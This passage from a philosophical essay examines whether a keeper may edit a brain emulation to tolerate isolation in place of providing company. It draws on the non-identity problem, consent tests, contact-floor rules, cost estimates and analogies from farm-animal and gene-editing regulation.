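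In 2011 the philosopher Clare Palmer applied this problem to Paul Thompson's claim that hens bred to be blind are better off than they might otherwise be. Palmer replied that such a hen couldn't have lived as a sighted hen, since the breeder would have produced a different hen instead. If benefiting an animal means making it better off, breeding the hen blind doesn't benefit her. It doesn't harm her either, so the argument counts against both people who defend such breeding for her sake and people who say it injures her. Palmer's *Does breeding a bulldog harm it?* (2012) makes a similar point about dogs bred with unavoidable health problems.

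One response to the non-identity argument is to compare whole outcomes. A world with less suffering may be better even if it isn't better for any particular hen, and a world in which the keeper runs sociable emulations with friends may be better than one in which it runs lonely hermits. Palmer thinks this response is much easier for people who judge acts by their consequences than for people who believe in rights. *Animal Disenhancement in Moral Context* also answers the argument, partly by looking at the character of the people who make such animals. Palmer had already doubted this approach, because someone could do the work with humility and compassion. That might describe an engineer who wanted to spare emulations pain, but it's less convincing as a description of a keeper who wanted to save the cost of a companion.

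The non-identity problem doesn't excuse what the keeper does next, either. In 1982 the philosopher Gregory Kavka imagined a couple who conceive a child to sell it into slavery. The child's life is worth living, and without the sale it would never have existed, but hardly anyone would think this makes the sale acceptable. Palmer similarly says that a believer in animal rights could still object to how people use a blind hen once she exists. So the hermit's copy can complain if it later asks for a visitor and the keeper refuses, even if it can't complain of having been chosen.

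### Whether an edited stored copy is the same person

Palmer's argument doesn't cover changes to an individual who already exists, so it matters whether Ruth's stored file counts as such an individual. Nothing in the file is conscious, so nobody would feel the edit. That doesn't settle the question, because an unconscious patient doesn't feel an operation either and is still an existing individual.

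Bostrom and Shulman think that running an emulation can be a way for the scanned person to survive, much like waking from a coma. If so, editing the file is like operating on Ruth without her permission while she is in a coma, and she could complain when she woke. *Replication Ethics* (2017) points out that consciousness alone doesn't establish survival, since a conscious emulation of someone's brain might be a different person. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) also says that it may be unclear whether an exact or nearly exact copy is a new person or another instance of the original.

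If the emulation is a new person whose life begins when the keeper first runs the file, the keeper might say that the edit harmed nobody, because the edited emulation never had any other life. But Palmer distinguishes breeding a blind hen from feeding adult hens a chemical that blinds their embryos. The chemical can harm or benefit a particular chick, because that chick would otherwise have been able to see. Changing a few settings in Ruth's file seems more like using the chemical. Without the edit, the file would have produced an emulation with the same memories, skills and sense of humour, but it would have missed Ruth's sister. Running the hermit's file instead is more like breeding from different parents.

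A much larger edit might produce a different person. Shulman and Bostrom mention that radical changes to a human mind could destroy the person's identity. If only harm to a particular individual mattered, the keeper would have a better excuse for rewriting most of Ruth's file than for changing one feeling. That is a good reason to doubt that such harm is all that matters.

The keeper also can't treat the emulation as the original person when relying on that person's consent, then as someone else when the emulation complains. *Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018) asks whether an emulation would be legally bound by a contract that only the original human had signed. Suppose Ruth signed a form agreeing to the edit. If the emulation is Ruth, her signature may count, but she can also complain if the edit goes further than she agreed. If the emulation is someone new, Ruth's signature can't count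 as its consent. At most, she could consent on its behalf as a parent does for a child, and parents are supposed to agree only to what is good for the child.

Chomanski's suggestion about protection agencies also depends on whether emulation preserves identity. If it does, people could hire an agency before being scanned. If it doesn't, each emulation would have to arrange its own protection after it started running, and by then the edit might have removed its reasons for wanting any.

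Whatever the answer, Ruth has a complaint of her own if she is still alive. She may have agreed to a scan for medical research and then discovered that someone with her memories is living alone and doesn't care about her family.

### Three tests of consent

Nobody seems to have proposed a test of consent for this edit, but a keeper could try to get a more reliable answer from Ruth's emulation in at least three ways.

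The simplest approach is to ask the emulation before making the edit. Its answer means little unless company is one of the options. An emulation that must choose between an edit and thirty lonely days will probably choose the edit, just as most people facing an operation choose an anaesthetic, but here the keeper has chosen to impose the isolation. The agreement should also specify how long the edit will last and how many copies it covers. Someone who agrees to a month alone hasn't agreed to thirty years, or to having a thousand copies spend a month alone.

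The keeper could also make the edit reversible and give the emulation the controls. This would work badly after a desire edit, because the edit may also have removed the emulation's wish to care about company again. It would be safer for the edit to wear off automatically, as a dose of diazepam does, and for the emulation to be able to renew it only while unedited. The emulation would then get its old feelings back without having to ask for them.

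A third test is to restore the original settings and ask again. The keeper could do this by starting a copy saved before the edit, but that copy would know nothing about the month alone and could only repeat its earlier guess about whether it would like the isolation. It would also be another mind for someone to look after. Bradley and Saad make a related point about Emma, that saving backups might reduce the number of minds the company destroys, but only by creating more minds, and it is unclear what would stop someone from eventually deleting the backups.

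It would be better to restore the settings but keep the memories of the edited period, so that the emulation knows what both states were like. The keeper should ask whether it wants the edit while it has company, because if it is still alone it will again be choosing between loneliness and the edit. It could try the edit for a day, then a week, then a month, and give its opinion after each. If it hated the first day, the trial would have done little harm.

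Even this test could mislead. The restored emulation might look back on a peaceful month and find it horribly empty, although it didn't seem empty at the time. After thirty years, restoration could bring a great deal of grief at once. The emulation might ask for the edit again to escape the pain, but that wouldn't show that the original edit was right.

The test also works less well for emulations that the keeper never edited while they were running. If the keeper edited Ruth's file before starting it, restoring the original settings would give the emulation a need for company that it remembered from Ruth's life but had never felt itself. The hermit's copy has no earlier settings to restore.

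### When the edited and unedited versions disagree

Suppose Ruth's emulation agrees to the edit for a month and tells the keeper to reverse it afterwards. On day thirty, the edited emulation says it has never been happier and asks to stay as it is.

Derek Parfit described a similar conflict that doesn't involve editing. A young Russian with socialist ideals expects to inherit a large estate and wants to give the land to the peasants. He worries that he will become more selfish with age, so he signs a document giving the land away, which he can cancel only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise never to consent, even if he begs her to. When he is older, he asks her to consent. She may feel that she made her promise to the young man, and that the older one can't release her from it.

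If the keeper always did what the edited emulation asked, any keeper could get approval for an edit after making it. Always following the earlier instructions, however, would leave emulations no way to change their minds. Restoring the emulation against its will would also mean editing a running emulation without its present consent, which is what Ruth could have complained about originally.

After one month, the keeper should probably follow the earlier instructions. The emulation's new preference is recent and comes from the edit, and once restored, the emulation can still choose to return to the edited state. After thirty years the answer is less clear, because the edited emulation may have interests and work that it loves, and many of the people it would start to miss may be dead. Reversing the edit becomes harder to justify the longer it stays in place, which gives a dishonest keeper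 a reason to delay.

The conflict is worse if Ruth's emulation never agreed to the edit. The unedited version would have wanted the keeper to undo it, but the edited version objects. The keeper can't correct the original wrong without forcing another change on someone who is happy. The keeper shouldn't be the one to decide what to do, because keeping the emulation alone saves the keeper money.

Because emulations can be copied, both versions could get some of what they want. The keeper could copy the edited emulation, restore the copy's original settings and leave the other as it is. This wouldn't fully satisfy the unedited Ruth, who didn't want to become a recluse and would know that a version of her still was one. Her sister would have to get used to one Ruth who called her and another who didn't. Running both would also cost about as much as giving the emulation a companion.

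## Whether the edit meets a contact rule or evades it

Suppose a government has adopted a contact floor, and the keeper of Ruth's emulation wants to edit it to tolerate isolation and then leave it alone in its flat for thirty days. The rule might be an input standard requiring an hour of company in each day the emulation experiences, an outcome standard requiring only that it isn't in distress, or a combination of the two.

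The table shows what happens if the keeper makes one edit, the edit works perfectly and nobody visits.

| | An hour of company a day | No distress | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Display edit | fails | fails, but looks like a pass | fails |
| Feeling edit | fails | passes, unless refusals frustrate the emulation | fails |
| Desire edit | fails | passes only if the loneliness goes too | fails |
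| Dependence edit | fails | fails | fails |

An edit can replace company only under the outcome standard, and that standard can favour the wrong edit. A feeling edit passes because it removes the distress, even if the emulation's memory is getting worse. A dependence edit would protect the memory, but it fails because the emulation is still distressed. The government could require the emulation to be healthy as well as free of distress, and the keeper would then need both edits.

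Counting hours of contact also has weaknesses. The keeper could meet the requirement by confining the emulation with a companion it loathes, or by putting two emulations with desire edits in one room, where they would read for an hour and ignore each other. The Mandela Rules count only meaningful human contact, but an inspector would struggle to judge what was meaningful to an emulation that no longer cared about anyone.

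The combined rule would at least rule out the loathed companion, and it wouldn't ban edits. A keeper who provided the daily hour could still make a feeling edit to help the emulation through the other twenty-three, but couldn't use the edit to avoid the cost of company.

### The argument that the edit complies

A keeper who had broken the wording of an hours rule could still claim to have respected its purpose:

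1. The rule exists to prevent the harm that isolation causes.
2. The edited emulation suffers none of that harm.
3. If a keeper has already achieved the purpose of a rule, nobody has a good reason to enforce its wording.
4. So nobody has a good reason to make this keeper provide company.

Bostrom and Shulman list a greater capacity "to withstand adversity" as a possible benefit of altering minds, and they think that what is good for an AI may be very different from what is good for a human. A government that wrote a contact rule with only unedited emulations in mind may not have considered an emulation that is fine alone.

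The second premise is doubtful because nobody has shown, even in mice, that relieving the unpleasantness of isolation prevents the damage. If the edits both relieved the unpleasantness and prevented the damage, people would still disagree about whether losing friendship harms someone who doesn't miss it. A legislature could require contact without settling that disagreement, partly because it wants emulations to have friends.

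The first premise also leaves out how contact protects against other kinds of mistreatment. Bostrom and Shulman point out that someone could create, imprison and abuse digital minds inside a computer without anyone seeing, and suggest that society may need something like child protective services. Teachers sometimes discover that a child is in trouble because they see the child every day for other reasons. A regular companion would similarly know how Ruth's emulation usually talks, and might notice that it had stopped mentioning her sister, or that it believed ten days had passed when thirty had.

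The keeper could reply that inspectors can look for abuse without keeping anyone company. Bostrom and Shulman describe a digital inspector with full access to a private computer. It would report any crime it found, then discard its memories so that no private information leaked. Its source code could be open for everyone to check. Such an inspector might find a display edit that would fool a friend. A companion running on the keeper's own computer would be an unreliable witness, because the keeper could edit it too.

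So this purpose adds a condition to the keeper's argument but doesn't defeat it. A keeper who replaced company with an edit would also have to let in somebody they didn't control. A keeper who provides company would have to do the same, unless some of the visitors already come from outside.

The third premise fails for the same reason that a driver who could stop safely at twice the speed limit still has to obey it. The limit applies to everyone partly because the police can't test each driver's reflexes at the roadside and partly because drivers overrate themselves. A keeper judging their own edit has the same bias, and also has money at stake. A government may have chosen to count hours of contact so that its inspectors wouldn't have to argue with each keeper about what an emulation feels.

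If the government wrote an outcome standard, the keeper doesn't need the third premise, because the standard's wording matches its purpose. The argument is therefore a reasonable reading of an outcome standard, but it gives the keeper only a weak case for being exempted from an input standard.

### The argument that the edit evades the rule

Suppose the law makes landlords heat their flats to 18 degrees, and one landlord finds it cheaper to put a drug in the water that stops his tenants from feeling cold. They could still get hypothermia, so he switches to a better drug that keeps them healthy and comfortable at 5 degrees. They no longer suffer any of the harm the law was supposed to prevent, but they would have good reason to be furious, because he owed them heat and changed them to avoid supplying it.

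A minimum contact requirement gives the emulation a claim on its keeper. If the keeper can end that claim by editing away the need for contact, the keeper has to provide company only as long as that is more convenient than making the edit. According to this argument, a duty protects no one if the person bound by it can discharge it by altering the person it is owed to.

That conclusion is too strong. Even an outcome standard that allowed edits would forbid a keeper to ignore an emulation's misery or merely hide it. An emulation given a good edit to its feelings would be better off than one whose keeper did nothing. But the rule would not protect the emulation's say over its own mind. If Ruth's emulation could veto the edit, its keeper would have to provide company, and the duty would regain most of its force. The landlord's case changes in the same way if the tenants know about the drug,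 can have a warm flat instead, and choose the drug because they like cold air.

A government could also close the gap by basing the standard on the emulation as it was before the keeper edited it. The keeper would owe Ruth's emulation whatever company it needed before the edit, so an edit could make it happier but couldn't reduce what the keeper owed. If the keeper edited an emulation before starting it, the standard would be based on the unedited file. Copies of a natural hermit would be entitled to little company, because they would need little even without an edit.

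### Anaesthetics, vaccines and drugs for craving

Doctors and hospitals often meet their duties by altering people. A surgeon who has to spare a patient pain gives an anaesthetic, and a hospital that has to protect its nurses from hepatitis B offers them a vaccine. Altering someone can be a good way of looking after them, so anyone who argues that the edit evades the contact rule needs to explain why it is different.

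But the hospital didn't create the virus and can't remove it from every patient. Suppose instead that a factory is leaking poison, and the owner inoculates the workers because that costs less than mending the pipe. Even if the inoculation works, this looks like evasion. Workplace safety rules commonly require employers to remove a danger if they can, and to equip people to withstand it only if they can't. A keeper who could provide company is in the factory owner's position, because the keeper is causing the isolation.

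The medical comparison also suits some edits better than others. A vaccine leaves a nurse's wishes and affections as they were, and a well-made dependence edit might do the same. A general anaesthetic lasts a few hours and allows an operation the patient needs. A feeling edit would be quite similar if it got an emulation through two unavoidable days alone, but not if it lasted for years so that the emulation could do more work for its keeper.

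The closest medical equivalent of a desire edit may be a drug that reduces the craving for alcohol. People take such drugs because they would rather not want a drink. Someone who wished they cared less about other people might want a desire edit for the same reason, but Ruth has never wished that.

### Company for an emulation that has no use for it

By day ten, the edited emulation might find a visitor boring and prefer to keep reading. Making it sit through an hour of conversation would waste its time and the visitor's. A copy of a natural hermit might even find the hour unpleasant.

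A government can avoid some of this by requiring keepers to offer company without requiring emulations to accept it, just as a prison can offer exercise without forcing prisoners to take it. This works for the hermit, who declines because of his own temperament, but not after a desire edit, because the keeper has then caused the refusal. The government could treat a refusal as valid only if the keeper hadn't edited the emulation's social needs.

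But then the edited emulation would still get visitors it didn't want. A better remedy might be to charge its keeper what contact would have cost, and spend the money on inspections or on contact for emulations that want it. The keeper would gain nothing from the edit, and nobody would have to endure a pointless conversation. But rich keepers might treat the charge as a permit fee, so it might be safer to ban new edits of this kind and charge only for emulations that keepers had already edited.

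### What a keeper could save

The following prices are invented. Suppose that an hour of company a day costs the keeper £2 per copy, mostly because the emulation isn't working during that hour. Developing the edit costs £3 million, and adding it to further copies costs nothing. If the keeper runs *n* copies for *d* days each, company costs £2 × *n* × *d*. The edit is cheaper when

*n* × *d* > 1,500,000

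| Copies | Time alone | Cost of company | Cost of the edit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 30 days | £60 | £3 million |
| 1,000 | 30 days | £60,000 | £3 million |
| 50,000 | 30 days | £3 million | £3 million |
| 1,000,000 | 30 days | £60 million | £3 million |
| 1,000 | 30 years | £21.9 million | £3 million |

Nobody would develop the edit for Ruth's emulation alone. But once a large keeper has paid to develop it, a small keeper who gets it free can save £60 by using it on a single emulation. The edit could therefore spread to keepers who would otherwise have provided company.

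These savings are legal only if the government allows edits to replace company. Under an hours rule, the keeper of a million copies would have to break the law to save £57 per copy over thirty days. If inspectors caught one copy in a hundred, the fine would have to exceed £5,700 per copy caught to outweigh the saving. Over thirty years, the saving would rise to almost £21,900 per copy and the necessary fine to about £2.2 million. But an edit in one copy is probably in the others too, so a single discovery could lead inspectors to all of them.

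The government could also make contact cheaper. If emulations talked to colleagues while they worked, the keeper might lose almost no output. At a penny a day, contact for a million copies would cost £300,000 for the thirty days, and a keeper would have little reason to spend £3 million on an edit. Cheaper contact might achieve more than fines, though it wouldn't help with jobs an emulation has to do alone.

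### Losing distress as a measure

An inspector can learn something about how a keeper treats an unedited emulation from its loneliness, which eases when a visitor comes and gets worse when visits stop. After a feeling edit, the loneliness stays near zero whatever the keeper does, so a low reading could mean either that the emulation has plenty of friends or that it would not feel lonely even if it had none.

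The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Genome editing and farmed animal breeding* (2021) raises the same problem. It warns that breeding animals to tolerate poor conditions without obvious damage to their health could mask that the conditions are unacceptable. This is clearly right about an animal that stays healthy in a crowded shed but hates being there. If the animal doesn't mind, a hedonist could say there is nothing wrong to mask, except any pleasure it is missing. An inspector who sees only a healthy, quiet animal can't tell whether it minds.

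Edits could also mislead a government about unedited emulations. Suppose that 1,000 emulations live alone and 400 of them complain. Keepers then edit 900 of the 1,000 so that they never complain. If 40 per cent of the remaining 100 still complain, the number of complaints falls from 400 to 40, although nobody has received any extra visits. A minister might conclude that isolation is a minor problem and reduce the required hours of contact, which would hurt the 100 emulations that still get lonely. Separate figures for edited and unedited emulations would prevent this mistake, but only if keepers had to declare their edits.

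Inspectors could try to replace the missing measure by running an unedited copy in the same flat and seeing how it felt. That would show how bad the conditions were for an unedited mind, but it would make the copy lonely. The Nuffield Council thinks farms should give animals positive experiences as well as remove the causes of suffering, and inspectors could also measure an emulation's enjoyment if the feeling edit left pleasure intact. But the emulation might get all its enjoyment from books, so its pleasure wouldn't show whether it had any company.

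The simplest reliable check is to count the hours of company the emulation gets. An outcome standard would allow an edit to the emulation's feelings because the emulation feels no distress afterward, but the edit makes distress a worse guide to whether the emulation is all right.

### How farm-animal rules treat altered animals

No law seems to cover edits to emulations, but farming regulators have had to consider animals bred or altered to suit their housing. A clause in the European Union's main general law on farm animals, *Council Directive 98/58/EC of 20 July 1998 concerning the protection of animals* (1998), bars anyone from keeping an animal for farming unless they can reasonably expect, "on the basis of its genotype or phenotype", that they can do so "without detrimental effect on its health or welfare". Genotype means the animal's genes, and phenotype means its actual body and behaviour.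 The clause looks well suited to stopping farmers from keeping breeds that suffer because of their breeding, such as chickens that grow too heavy for their legs.

The clause would do little to stop a keeper from editing an emulation, even if a government copied it and replaced genes with software settings. If "kept" meant kept in the conditions the keeper had planned, the clause would forbid running Ruth's unedited emulation alone but would allow this once an edit had removed the detriment. If "kept" meant kept in any decent conditions, the clause would have no bearing on isolation, because even the unedited emulation would pass by doing well with company.

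Another part of Directive 98/58/EC requires member states to take account of an animal's species, its "degree of development, adaptation and domestication" and its bodily and behavioural needs. A keeper could claim that an edited emulation had adapted to living alone. An opponent could answer that it was still a copy of a human, and that the standard should be human needs. The wording supports both arguments, so a contact floor that used it would also have to specify whose adaptations count.

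As of 2024, EU Monitor's *Directive 1998/58* listed the law as valid with no end date. The directive no longer binds the United Kingdom, but English regulations from 2007 contain almost the same clause about genotype and phenotype.

The Nuffield Council on Bioethics proposed something much closer to a ban on the edit. In a foreword, the philosopher John Dupré, who led the inquiry, describes pigs so crowded and bored that they chew each other's tails. He says breeders shouldn't solve this by producing pigs without tails, or pigs "so docile as not to be bothered by boredom". The council recommended standards, enforceable by a national authority, that would bar anyone from breeding animals "merely so that they may better endure conditions of poor welfare". The standards would also forbid breeding that leaves animals less able to take pleasure in the things that make their lives good.

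The second part of this recommendation would rule out a desire edit that also destroyed the pleasure of friendship. The first part would rule out a feeling edit, but the word "merely" would let a keeper avoid the rule by saying that the edit also made the emulation calmer or better at its job. Replacing "merely" with "mainly" would help, though inspectors would still have to work out the keeper's motives.

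Elsewhere the council suggests a test that depends less on motive, asking whether an alteration would help animals live better in good conditions or only prevent or disguise the effects of bad ones. An emulation with plenty of friends would gain very little from an edit for tolerating isolation, but it might gain something from a dependence edit in case it was cut off one day. The test allows some edits that could benefit any emulation and rejects those that are useful only to someone whose keeper leaves them alone.

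The council found no general reason to prefer either changing an animal or changing its surroundings, and accepts that altering an animal's biology may sometimes be the more proportionate choice. But anyone judging this has to compare the alteration with other ways of achieving the same legitimate aim. If a keeper could easily provide company, altering the animal would not be the more proportionate choice.

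These were recommendations to government and industry, and Parliament didn't adopt the recommended ban on breeding animals to endure poor conditions when it passed England's *Genetic Technology (Precision Breeding) Act 2023*. The Act covers plants and animals with genetic changes that could also have come from traditional breeding. Before selling such a vertebrate, a developer must declare that they don't expect the new trait to harm the health or welfare of the animal or its descendants. They must also assess the risks and explain how they looked for them. An advisory body checks whether they did this properly, and a minister decides whether to authorise sales.

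A developer could probably make that declaration truthfully about Dupré's docile pigs. The declaration concerns harm caused by the trait, so if the pigs lived badly in a bare pen, the developer could blame the pen. The Act lets ministers define in later regulations when a trait counts as harming welfare, so they could close or widen this loophole. Under a copy of the Act, an emulation's keeper could use the same loophole by blaming any harm on the isolation rather than the edit.

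The Act's provisions on what happens after approval are more useful. Ministers can make developers report on the health and welfare of the animals and their descendants, even if someone else now owns them. They can also take powers to suspend or withdraw an authorisation if the animals do badly or the developer fails to report. Similar reporting rules for emulations would let a government follow an edit through every copy, including any the keeper had sold. Withdrawing approval could also do more good for emulations than for farm animals, because a keeper could restore an emulation's earlier settings. With gene-edited pigs, withdrawal can stop a developer from selling more but can't reverse the edit in those that already exist.

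Public reporting might strengthen such a system. The Ecologist's *Gene edited meat 'on dinner plates soon'* (2026) describes a government-owned research centre in New Zealand that had to publish yearly reports on its genetic experiments after campaigners took it to court. One report form included a "Yes or No" question about whether the work had gone to plan, and researchers had to explain any adverse effects on welfare. They reported that a gene-edited calf was born blind. The centre closed in June 2025, and the campaigners believe the reports contributed. The centre may have had other reasons to close, but a keeper would probably find a public record harder to ignore than a private inspection.

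England may never use the Act's system for animals. When The Ecologist's article appeared, the government still hadn't authorised the sale of gene-edited farm animals, though it was expected to propose new legislation soon. HGF Law's *Precision-Bred Plants* (2026) explains that an agreement with the European Union lets England keep its separate rules for plants temporarily, but the exception doesn't cover animals. England will revoke the whole framework on 17 October 2029. Even the rules for plants are in difficulty, according to FarmingUK's *Gene-edited food labelling row returns after court ruling*, because the High Court found that the minister had received incorrect advice about his powers when he made them.

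The Act also applies only to particular genetic techniques. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics notes in *Farming tomorrow* (2023) that its own recommendations mostly covered all commercial breeding, whatever the technology. A contact floor should be equally broad. If it restricted only direct changes to an emulation's settings, a keeper could get the same result by altering copies at random and selecting the one that complained least, or by simulating a drug and leaving it switched on. American federal prisons already forbid staff to use psychiatric medication to control behaviour unrelated to mental illness. A rule for emulations could likewise restrict interventions by their purpose, whatever the method.

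### Exceptions and their safeguards

Company may sometimes be impossible, as on a probe near Neptune whose computer can run only one emulation. Radio signals from Earth take about four hours to arrive, so the emulation could get letters but couldn't hold a conversation. A feeling edit combined with a dependence edit might be the kindest way to run it. A desire edit would be harder to defend, because the emulation might stop caring about the letters.

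However, somebody chose to send a small computer with one emulation on it. If keepers could make contact impossible and then rely on that, the exception would cover almost any isolation they wanted. An authority independent of the keeper should therefore check before launch whether the probe could carry a companion, or whether the emulation could stay paused until it had something to do. The same goes for an emulation that runs too fast for human visitors, since its keeper could usually slow it down. The keeper should also have to reverse the edit as soon as company became possible.

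Short gaps in contact are easier to justify. If a companion's computer broke down and took two days to repair, a feeling edit could spare Ruth's emulation some misery while it was alone. The main safeguard here is a limit that keepers can't get round. Suppose the limit were 15 days in a row, as it is for solitary confinement under the Mandela Rules. A keeper could send a visitor for one hour after every 15 days, and the emulation would be alone for 360 of every 361 hours, or 99.7 per cent of the time. A limit on the total time alone in a year would prevent this.

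Copying creates another loophole. A keeper could run an emulation alone for 15 days, delete it and start again from the same file. After 24 copies, the keeper would have 360 days of solitary work without leaving any copy alone longer than the rule allows. The authority should count successive copies of a file as one emulation. It should also require the edit to expire at the end of the gap, so that a keeper who wanted to prolong it would have to apply again.

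An emulation might also request the edit, perhaps because it wants a month to finish a novel and knows it would otherwise spend the time missing people. The tests of consent would still apply. Most importantly, someone other than the keeper or anyone the keeper pays should ask the emulation whether it wants the edit, while it has company and could continue to have it. If the keeper owns the rights to the novel, the person asking should check especially carefully where the idea for the edit came from.

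Bostrom and Shulman suggest another safeguard: letting an earlier saved version of a mind observe the effects of a change and then approve or veto it. A week into the novelist's month, someone could run the version saved before the edit and show it how the edited version was living. The earlier version would still care about the friends the edited one had stopped missing, so it might object to something the edited one wouldn't notice, such as an unanswered letter from a sister. But it would see the month only from outside, and someone would have to look after it too.

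Bostrom and Shulman also warn against permanent changes that could remove the will to reverse them. Editing a desire might do this, so the novelist should choose an end date before the edit begins, and the keeper should have no power to extend it.
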